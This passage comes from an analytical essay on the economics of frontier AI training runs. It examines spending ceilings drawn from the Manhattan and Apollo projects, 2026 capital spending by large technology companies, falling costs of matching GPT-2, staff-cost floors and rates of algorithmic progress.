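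The paper's long-run growth rate of about 7% therefore applies to the AI sector. The whole economy would approach that rate only as AI came to produce nearly all output. By 2050, the expected gain from AI is about 30% of the original US economy in the moderate scenario and 231% in the top one, equivalent to 1.0% and 4.7% a year over 26 years. The outcomes behind these expected values are uneven, and in 44% of the simulations no further jump occurs between 2030 and 2050.

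### Growth that the project itself would cause

This growth can't help pay for a project that has to succeed before the growth begins. Suppose a $1.28 trillion training run would produce the first AI able to replace most workers. World output might then grow by 30% a year, but the run has to be paid for earlier, while output is still growing by 2.5% a year. A forecaster who uses 30% for g is therefore assuming that the project has already happened.

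Earlier and smaller AI systems would affect output before the project, so their effect belongs in the growth rate. To raise average growth from 2.5% to 5% over 21 years, they would have to make the world economy about 66% larger than it would otherwise be. Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic scenario adds about 59% of today's world output by 2050, which is a smaller share of the larger 2050 economy. Earlier AI systems could plausibly add about half a percentage point a year to growth, but reaching 5% through them alone would require a larger gain than in that scenario.

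Lenders and shareholders can also provide money before the growth arrives, if they expect a share of it. Suppose that success would raise world output by 10%, or $12.8 trillion a year, and that the project's owners could keep a tenth of the gain, or $1.28 trillion a year. That income, if permanent, would be worth about $8.5 trillion to investors who require a 15% return, the rate Wachter and Wachter use for AI. The project would then be worth funding if its chance of success were at least 15%.

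That money becomes more expensive when people expect rapid growth. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save. They will also pay less for an investment that does well only when everyone is already better off. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the return moderately cautious investors require on shares rises by about 3.7 percentage points if AI comes to dominate the economy, and by much less if it stays small. If the required return rose from 15% to 18.7%, the project in the example would need a 19% chance of success.

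Borrowing does not enlarge the economy in the year of the project. The chips, power stations and engineers must still come out of that year's output, so somebody has to consume less or give up other investments. The prospect of faster growth therefore changes the share of output people are willing to spend on the project, so the calculation should account for it in the spending ceiling instead of the growth rate.

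## What share of output would be spent on one project

Nobody has the power to spend world output as a whole, so economic growth alone doesn't fund a large AI project. A government, a company or investors must provide the money, and they all have other uses for it. Forecasters often assume that spending on one project stops at about 1% of the largest economy's output. That guess is defensible, but the past projects it is based on support it less strongly than they first appear to.

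### Who controls the money

A government controls only the part of national output that it taxes and borrows, so a project takes a larger share of its budget than of output. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress, reports that the Apollo moon programme took 0.4% of US output and 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, its peak year. These figures imply that federal spending was about 18% of output. At that ratio, a project costing 1% of output in a single year would take more than 5% of the federal budget, most of which is already assigned to other uses.

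A company can spend the cash that its business brings in. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together generated $498 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Turkish financial news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). That is about 2% of US output at an annual rate, but it is divided among four rivals. Their combined cash also grew by 24% in a year, many times faster than the world economy, so the budgets available for AI projects can change at a very different rate from world output.

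To spend more than its own cash, a company has to persuade lenders or shareholders that they will get their money back. Suppose it spends 1% of US output, or $326 billion, on training a model. If investors want a 15% return and a better model makes this one worthless after two years, the model has to earn about $200 billion a year after running costs. If it kept its value forever, $49 billion a year would be enough. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reportedly had annualised revenue approaching $45 billion, before any costs, in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

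A government that wants a weapon or a lead over a rival doesn't need revenue from the project, so it may be willing to spend a sum that a company couldn't afford.

### Where the 1% ceiling comes from

Cotra proposed the 1% ceiling in the 2020 Bio Anchors forecast, and Hadshar quotes the reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra estimated that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's US output, spread over five years, and that Apollo cost 3.6% over its four peak years. Based on these figures, Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than about 1% of the largest country's output on the computation for one training run. After reaching that level, spending would grow only as fast as that country's economy, at about 3% a year.

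Stine's official comparison gives lower figures.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of US output, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total cost as a share of one year's US output | About 1% | About 2.5% |

The last row is calculated from the following figures. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, when US output was about $228 billion a year. Apollo cost $19.4 billion in total, 6.5 times the $3.0 billion spent in its peak year, and that peak spending was 0.4% of output.

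Cotra's 3.6% for Apollo would require spending to average 0.9% of US output a year for four years, more than twice the official peak. The figure probably covers all of NASA. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put NASA's whole budget at around 0.8% of US output at the peak.

Another problem is that the historical figures cover whole projects, while the ceiling applies only to the computation for the final training run. Cotra thought a whole AI project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as that run. If 1% to 2.5% of output is the most a country will spend on a whole project, the ceiling for the run itself should be between 0.1% and 1.25%. Cotra's 1% is near the top of that range.

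Private investors have spent far more than 1% of national income on an industry when they expected a profit. By the usual estimates, British railway companies spent around 7% of national income on construction in 1847, at the height of the railway boom. This is good evidence of how much private money can go into an industry, but weak evidence about a single training run, because the money went to many separate lines, and each could start earning fares when it opened. Investors did not have to commit all their money to one project whose value nobody could judge until the end, though many still lost heavily.

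### Too high for a company?

One objection to the ceiling is that no company could spend that much on one training run. Amazon, the biggest investor of the four, plans $220 billion of capital spending across its whole business in 2026, and the ceiling is one and a half times that amount.

In 2019 the largest technology companies each had $50–100 billion in cash and a market value of close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10–50% of its market value, or $100–500 billion, for a project of this kind.

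Market values have risen a lot since then. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its results for the third quarter of 2026, a loss of half a trillion dollars. This implies that the company was still worth about $3.3 trillion. Under Cotra's rule it could borrow between $330 billion and $1.7 trillion, so even the low end would just pay for a run at the ceiling.

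Lenders and shareholders have accepted more modest sums. The four companies and Oracle together sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian regional outlet LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them over $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

Shareholders have started to object to heavy spending on data centres. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Investors cut almost $900 billion from the value of the big technology companies after the results, Finance.ua reports, although slower growth in Google's search business was part of the reason. The companies can rent out data centres or use them for other work, so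 a single training run with an uncertain result would be harder to justify to shareholders.

One could also argue that the ceiling should be 1% of world output, because these companies have customers all over the world. That is about four times as much, so it would add two doublings of spending. However, cooperation is looser between countries than within one, so a lower percentage seems appropriate, which roughly offsets the larger total.

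### Too low for a government in a race?

A government that fears a rival might spend more than 1%. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of US output was about $122 billion in 2025, and 0.8%, NASA's peak share, was about $244 billion. A programme that spent the larger sum every year for three years would cost $732 billion, or 2.4% of one year's output. They estimate that it could pay for a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, thousands of times larger than GPT-4's.

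Berg and Ho assume ample political support rather than predict it. The Manhattan Project shows how much a budget can grow with such support. Its first estimate was about $148 million, and its final cost was fifteen times as large. In early 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project without knowing what it was for. The limit is higher still in a full-scale war, and Liu's assumption of half of all output came from the Second World War.

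A sense of emergency doesn't guarantee high spending. President Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy technology peaked at only 0.1% of US output. Stine points out that the energy programme had several conflicting goals and needed private customers, while the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear goal and the government as the customer. An AI race would have a foreign rival, as those two projects did, but it has no agreed test of success as clear as a moon landing.

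In all three programmes a rapid rise in funding led to a rapid fall. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the share of output a frightened government would spend this year will still be available in 2040.

### An extrapolation to $233 billion

The researcher Ben Cottier estimated when the largest training run would reach the ceiling, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). Cottier used $233 billion, which was 1% of US output in 2021, and started from the estimated costs of 124 AI systems published between 2009 and 2022. The estimates come from this formula:

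cost of run = FLOP used / (FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × hardware lifetime)

Cottier set utilisation, the fraction of a chip's top speed that developers achieve in training, at 35%. The hardware lifetime was two years, converted to seconds. The figure for how much speed a dollar buys came mainly from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's GPU trend. The result covers the hardware for the final training run and leaves out electricity, staff and earlier experiments.

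Across all 124 systems, the cost roughly tripled every year, growing by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56). For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, it grew by only about 60% a year, or 0.2 orders of magnitude (0.1 to 0.4).

| | Starting cost | Growth per year | Year it exceeds $233 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation | $3.27 million (2022) | 0.49 orders of magnitude | 2032 (2031–2036) |
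| Adjusted forecast | $380 million (2025) | 0.2 orders of magnitude | 2040 (2033–2062) |

Cottier preferred the second forecast, which allows for a slowdown in spending and for biases in the cost estimates, but warned that the adjustments rested partly on intuition. The difference between 2032 and 2040 comes mostly from different assumptions about how soon spending growth will slow.

Growth in spending did not slow over the next two years. Berg and Ho put the largest run known by mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using Cottier's formula and their figure for the H100's speed per dollar, that run cost about $820 million. This is more than twice the adjusted forecast of $380 million, though well inside its range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. It is also about 13 times Epoch AI's $61 million estimate for the largest run of 2023. Two years of growth would have multiplied spending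 by 9.5 at Cottier's fast rate and by 2.5 at the slow rate.

Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and each estimate could be several times too high or too low. Starting from $820 million in 2025, spending would reach $233 billion in 2030 at the fast rate and in 2037 at the slow rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend, which is consistent with the $820 million figure, since Cotra had forecast a $1 billion run by 2025.

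The formula counts only the part of the chips' life that a run uses up. A 100-day run uses about a seventh of a two-year life, so a run that costs $233 billion would need chips worth $1.7 trillion, more than 7% of US output in 2021. Somebody has to buy all of them before the run can start. By the same method, Berg and Ho's $732 billion programme would count as a training run of only about $100 billion. A ceiling of 1% of output on the cost of a run therefore allows much more spending than the same ceiling on the purchase of the chips, unless the owner can use them for other work afterwards.

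### AI investment in 2026

The AI industry as a whole already spends the equivalent of more than 1% of US output. Four large technology companies raised their planned capital spending for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) both report that by October the companies expected to spend $720–740 billion.

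| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

The middle of the October range, $730 billion, is 2.2% of US output and 0.57% of world output. The 2.2% is more than five times Apollo's share of the US economy in its peak year. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US output. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America estimates capital spending by the big data-centre owners at up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

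Each of these figures covers more than the cost of one project. The four companies also build warehouses and offices, and they rent out a large share of their computers to thousands of customers. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's AI computing power the leading developers use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million by then, but installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI's share was therefore about 10–15%. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. These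 estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips.

A single developer also splits its computing between research, training and answering users' requests. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That total, which covers all of OpenAI's computing, is 0.15% of US output. Its largest training run must cost much less, so the industry's spending can pass 1% of US output while the largest single project remains far below that level.

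### How much the ceiling moves the date

The next table shows when the baseline project, which costs $1.28 trillion in 2026, would fit within various spending limits. It uses the baseline rates and assumes that each limit grows with world output.

| Limit on the project's cost | Amount in 2026 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's total cost, 2.5% of US output | $816 billion | 1 year |
| Cotra's ceiling, 1% of US output | $326 billion | 4 years |
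| All of Amazon's capital spending | $220 billion | 5 years |
| Middle of Epoch AI's range, 0.14% of world output | $180 billion | 6 years |
| Apollo's peak year, 0.4% of US output | $131 billion | 7 years |
| All of OpenAI's computing | $50 billion | 10 years |

The largest spending limit is 16 times the smallest, but the project becomes affordable under the largest less than nine years before it does under the smallest. If computing prices took 10 years to halve, the gap would be almost 24 years.

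### When spending reaches the ceiling

Spending on AI has recently grown much faster than computing prices have fallen. Unlike falling prices, this growth has to stop at some share of output. If spending doubles every d years, it reaches the ceiling after

time to ceiling = ln(ceiling / present spending) / (ln 2 / d − g)

The formula subtracts the economy's growth rate, g, because the ceiling rises as the economy grows. With real growth of 2.5% a year and a ceiling that starts at $326 billion, spending on a training run that costs $1 billion in 2026 would reach the ceiling in about 9 years if it doubled every year. If it doubled every two years, it would take 18. OpenAI's total spending on computing, starting from $50 billion, would reach the ceiling in about 3 years at the faster rate or 6 at the slower one. Total AI investment of $1 trillion that doubled every year would exceed world output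 in a little over 7 years.

In its Direct Approach model, Epoch AI makes spending slow down gradually as it approaches the ceiling:

actual spending = L × (1 − exp(−S / L))

L is the ceiling on spending, and S is what spending would be without a ceiling. While S is much smaller than L, actual spending is almost equal to S. When S equals L, actual spending is 63% of the ceiling, and when S is three times L, it is 95%. After that, spending grows only with world output.

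Rising spending can make a fixed-size project affordable long before the project becomes routine. If the largest run costs $1 billion now and spending doubles every year, a developer could pay for the baseline project in a little over 7 years, when its price has fallen to about $166 billion. If spending doubles every two years, this takes 11 to 12 years, and the price by then is about $53 billion. Both prices are below Cotra's ceiling. So if the boom in spending lasts, the routine date of 21 years is a poor estimate of when somebody will first do the project.

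Even if the industry slows down, the leading developers can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, quadrupling every year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

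Progress would continue after spending reached the ceiling, but more slowly. If spending doubles every year and computing prices halve every 2.5 years, a developer can buy 2.6 times as much computing each year as the year before. At the ceiling, the developer can buy only about 35% more each year, almost all of it because of falling prices. Under Wright's law, the gain would be smaller.

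## Whether a large AI project stays the same size

The affordability argument applies to projects of a fixed size. Leading AI developers, however, build about the largest model they can afford, so their projects grow as computing gets cheaper and budgets rise. The largest project therefore costs more each year, even though repeating any past project gets cheaper.

### Cheaper and more expensive at once

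The computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year. At those rates, the cost of the largest runs would grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports.

Suppose a run costs $100 million and is the largest of its year. Three years later, at these rates, the same computation costs about $30 million. The largest run that year uses 125 times as much computation and costs $3.8 billion.

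The cost-share formula needs one more term to cover the frontier project. Let s be the continuous rate at which its computation grows, with r and g as before:

frontier cost share after t years = present cost share × exp((s − r − g)t)

Setting s to zero gives the formula for a fixed-size project. If the frontier project grows fivefold a year, s is 1.61. At the baseline rates, where r + g is 0.326, the frontier project's share of world output then grows 3.6-fold a year, while a fixed-size project's share falls by 28% a year.

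Developers choose the size of the frontier project to fit their budgets, so somebody can always afford it. But it never becomes routine, because by the time many organisations can pay for a run of a given size, the leaders have moved on to a larger one. Forecasters therefore can't use the 21-year wait to predict when the best AI of the day will be cheap to build.

### What it costs to match GPT-2

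The cost of matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how quickly a fixed-size project can get cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI director at Tesla, has published that cost several times.

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a new model in 3.04 hours on a rented server with eight H100s, for about $73. It slightly beat GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every nine months, compared with every 2.5 years in the baseline case.

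By March, the cost had fallen to $48, according to the code's page, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025). It was about $15 on spare servers that the cloud company can take back at short notice.

Splitting the fall in cost between hardware and methods requires knowing how fast the old chips were. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put a TPU v3 at 12% of the speed of an H100. The $8 an hour may have been the price of a four-chip board, in which case the original run used 128 chips instead of 32. The table gives the split for both cases.

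| | If $8 rented one chip | If $8 rented four chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent for the speed of one H100, 2019 | $67 | $17 |
| The same, January 2026 | $3 | $3 |
| **Fall due to cheaper hardware** | **22-fold** | **6-fold** |
| H100-hours needed, 2019 | 645 | 2,580 |
| H100-hours needed, January 2026 | 24 | 24 |
| **Fall due to better methods** | **27-fold** | **106-fold** |

In the first case, hardware accounts for about half of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and the implied halving time for the price of computing is 1.6 years. In the second, hardware accounts for about a quarter, and the implied halving time is 2.8 years. The best evidence on AI hardware supports a halving time of 2 to 3 years, which fits the second case, so better methods probably account for most of the fall.

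"Methods" here covers anything that cuts training time on the same chips, including keeping them busier, storing numbers in fewer bits and choosing better training text. Between late January and early March 2026, contributors to *nanochat* cut training time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours on the same kind of server. Most of that saving, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came with a switch to an Nvidia text collection.

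An earlier attempt gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same type of server. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* (2024) reports that Karpathy needed 24 hours to reproduce GPT-2, at $28 an hour. By January 2026, the time had fallen to an eighth of that, while the hourly rent had fallen by only about a seventh. The time comparison is approximate because the 2024 and 2026 models may not have matched GPT-2 by the same test.

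If the cost of the baseline project fell 2.5-fold a year, it would become routine in about seven years instead of 21. However, GPT-2 is a very favourable example. It is tiny by current standards, so an enthusiast can try an improvement in a few hours. The $73 also covers only the final, successful run. Much of the saving came from knowledge and equipment that exist because of much larger projects. Nvidia would hardly have developed the H100, or prepared that training text, just for models like GPT-2.

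Nobody has yet done a project as large as the baseline, so there are no tested methods to copy. The cost of a project may fall much faster after somebody has done it than before, and the affordability argument is partly about the wait for the first attempt.

### How fast the largest runs get more expensive

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation at its release. They counted the value that the chips lost during each training run, plus the cost of electricity. In their method, chips lose about 28% of their value a year, because newer ones offer more speed for the money.

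Costs calculated this way grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Using cloud rental prices instead gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year, although individual costs were about twice as high. The most expensive run was GPT-4's, at $40 million, but buying the hardware for it cost an estimated $800 million.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database and finds that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* tracks whole companies and reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

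| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, Cottier and colleagues | 2016–2023 | 2.4-fold |
| Large training runs, Epoch AI | As of November 2026 | 3.5-fold |
| Most expensive run to date, Poleg | 2023–2026 | About 2-fold |
| All of OpenAI's computing, Epoch AI | As of November 2026 | 3-fold |
| All of Anthropic's computing, Epoch AI | 2023–2026 | 4-fold |

The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's TPUs, and excluding the models trained on them raises the growth rate to about 3-fold. Growth in Poleg's chart may be slower because developers rarely publish what they spend, so the database could be missing the most expensive recent runs.

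If GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, a tenfold rise puts the largest known training run at around $400 million in mid-2026. Cottier and colleagues expected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from $400 million, they would reach $1 billion around mid-2027, about six months later than expected.

The company figures are a poor guide to the cost of a single project. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Most of a developer's research computing goes on experiments and other work rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

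Frontier training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in computation since 2018 to longer runs and expects them to reach the nine-month economic limit around 2027. After that, developers could keep up the same growth in computation only by adding chips faster, so up-front hardware costs would rise more steeply.

### Staff costs put a floor under the price

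All of these figures for training runs leave out the cost of the people who design the model. Cottier and colleagues added that cost, and the cost of the computing used in experiments, for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra.

| Part of the development cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research and engineering staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
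| Electricity | 2–6% |

The affordability argument requires computation to be almost all of the cost, and for these models it clearly wasn't.

Let λ be the share of today's cost that goes on staff, and suppose that pay rises in step with world output. Then

cost share after t years = present cost share × [(1 − λ) × exp(−(r + g)t) + λ]

If labour makes up a third of the baseline project's cost, the total falls from 1% of world output to 0.40% after 7 years and 0.34% after 14. It cannot fall below 0.33%, which is $427 billion at the 2026 level of output and more than 300 times the routine threshold.

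If pay rose only as fast as income per person, population growth would lower the floor, but only by about 8% over 21 years at the projected rate of 0.4% a year.

But it is hard to believe that staff would account for a third of the cost of a project this large. At $330,000 per person per year, the median Cottier and colleagues assumed, $427 billion would employ 1.3 million people for a year. The table uses more realistic team sizes, with each team working for one year, and the baseline rates.

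| Team | Staff cost | Floor, as a share of world output | Wait until routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at $330,000 each | $330 million | 0.00026% | 22 years |
| 3,000 people at $330,000 each | $990 million | 0.00077% | 26 years |
| Everyone at Anthropic, at their present cost | $6.8 billion | 0.0053% | Never |

The last row uses figures from TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Anthropic had around 5,300 employees and spent $1.71 billion on them in its latest quarter. Almost two-thirds of that was in company shares, whose value depends on investors' enthusiasm, and many of the employees do not build models.

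How staff costs grow with computation is uncertain. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the total hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, and the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284. The staff share of costs hardly changed, so staff costs grew about as fast as hardware costs. Anthropic's accounts suggest that staff costs have since grown more slowly than computing costs. Staff made up about 26% of its combined spending on staff and computing in the first half of 2026, but only about 15% in the third quarter. These figures cover the whole company and span too few quarters to establish a trend.

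Repeating a known project takes far less labour than inventing it. Karpathy published the code for matching GPT-2, so a newcomer doesn't need a research team. Even so, labour soon becomes the main expense, because the $48 computing bill equals about 17 minutes' pay for a researcher earning $330,000 a year.

AI could also take over some of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write software) was doubling roughly every month. Work that moves from people to machines becomes part of the computing bill and gets cheaper as computing does. This would lower the minimum project cost set by researchers' pay, if the agents replace researchers instead of giving the same researchers more to do.

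Epoch AI estimates that servers account for only 60% of the cost of owning and running a large AI data centre, so the costs of buildings and power equipment matter too. Unlike salaries, these costs can fall along with the price of chips until energy efficiency stops improving, because more efficient chips need less power and space for the same computation.

### The price of a given result

The cost of using AI models differs between fixed-size and frontier projects in the same way as the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running models on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, a mock version of the AIME competition tests mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems.

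They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the amount of text that each model read and wrote during the test. This matters because recent "reasoning" models write long chains of working before they answer, so a model with a low price per word can have a high price per answer. Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how the price changed over time for a given score:

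log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × (time)

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible buyer would choose among those.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
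| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The software result is based on 13 observations and is compatible with no fall at all. The pace also depends heavily on model quality. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

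Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once because a small improvement on the best score can take far more computation. If the price of a unit of computation falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much computation, the record costs ten times more. The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders.

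On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the apparent progress among the best-value models coincided with higher spending per test. People who follow only the record scores will therefore overestimate how fast AI improves for a buyer on a fixed budget.

### How fast methods improve

A price for using a model includes the seller's profit, so Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the fall in hardware costs, which they assumed was 30% a year, they estimated algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's newer figure for chips would barely change the result.

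The estimate depends on which models are included. The next table compares it with other estimates and shows how each rate would change the baseline wait if it applied to the project's computation for the whole period.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Baseline wait |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | None | 21 years |
| Training language models, Epoch AI | About 3-fold | 5 years |
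| Science questions, best-value open models | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 5 years |
| Mathematics, best-value open models | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) | 5 years |
| Science questions, all open models | 0.85-fold, a rise (0.4 to 1.7) | 42 years |
| Mathematics, all open models | 1.9-fold (1.0 to 3.6) | 7 years |
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 7–9 years |
| Matching GPT-2, 2024–2026 | About 4-fold | 4 years |

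The second row comes from an essay by Epoch AI, which says the uncertainty is large. The rate covers pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI thinks the rate would be higher if it included later improvements to finished models.

The rows for open models show the cost of running a model, which can fall even if the cost of training does not. For example, a developer can spend more on training a small model so that it is cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues support their figure with a study that measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, excluding gains from hardware. But if that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year, which is closer to the GPT-2 figures for 2019 to 2026.

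Even at the lower of the GPT-2 rates, better methods would shorten the baseline wait by 12 years, far more than any plausible change in economic growth would. Better methods could therefore matter more than cheaper chips if the project needs to achieve a set result rather than perform a set number of operations.

A 3-fold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result is much harder to project over decades than a hardware trend. After 10 years, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 59,000. Nobody knows the minimum computation a given result requires, so there is no known limit, like the energy limit on hardware, to indicate when progress must stop.

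### Whether better methods raise total spending

Better methods make a project of fixed size cheaper, but they may also encourage developers to start larger ones. This possibility drew attention in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computation used for comparable models. Many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall, but Epoch AI argues in an essay that better methods will probably raise spending on AI computing, even as a share of economic output.

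The argument has two parts. Better methods raise the performance that developers can expect from a very large run, which makes such a run a more attractive investment. They also make AI services cheaper, and customers who can use AI in place of other things, especially human labour, will buy much more.

The second effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when relative prices change. In the standard model,

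change in spending on AI relative to everything else = (change in relative price)^(1 − σ)

If the price of AI falls by three quarters, relative spending on AI doubles when σ is 1.5, stays the same when σ is 1, and halves when σ is 0.5.

This is a more careful version of the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI warns against relying on the paradox itself. Economists dispute how well it describes modern energy markets, and more efficient cars have mostly just saved fuel.

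The history of computing supports both sides. As computers got cheaper, US spending on them grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of output in 2000. The share then fell to about 0.6% by the time Epoch AI published the essay, although prices kept dropping. One explanation is saturation. A person who already owns a phone gains little from a second one, however cheap. If AI follows this pattern, better methods will eventually reduce spending, and frontier projects will stop growing.

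Epoch AI replies that AI, unlike earlier computers, may be able to do most human work. Wages make up about 60% of US output, so AI that replaced workers completely could attract roughly a hundred times the present spending on computing hardware. The argument is coherent, but it assumes the success of the projects whose funding it is meant to explain.

Epoch AI also points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while methods improved quickly. Better methods therefore don't always reduce spending, but this doesn't show that better methods caused the rise. Investors might have spent as much, or more, if methods had improved slowly and each advance had needed more chips.

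Results from 2026 fit Epoch AI's view so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs were plummeting, but usage grew so fast that total spending kept rising. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times as high as a year earlier, and its computing bill was almost four times as high. Much of the growth came from businesses that use AI to write software and do office work, as one would expect if AI is replacing some labour. But the models also improved a great deal during that year, so the figures can't be used to separate the effect of lower prices from that of better products.

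Heavy spending by frontier developers funds many of the methods and chip designs that will later make a fixed-size project cheaper for someone who waits. In the meantime, those developers are bidding for the same chips, which helped push up the price of renting them in 2026.

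## What published forecasts show about the assumptions

Since at least the 1990s, forecasters have used falling computing prices to predict when advanced AI will arrive, and some of their inputs can now be checked. The most detailed of these forecasts, Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020), was about right on the price of computing and, up to 2025, on spending. It badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, the input Cotra had researched least. Economic growth was a minor input in all the forecasts.

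### Forecasts before Bio Anchors

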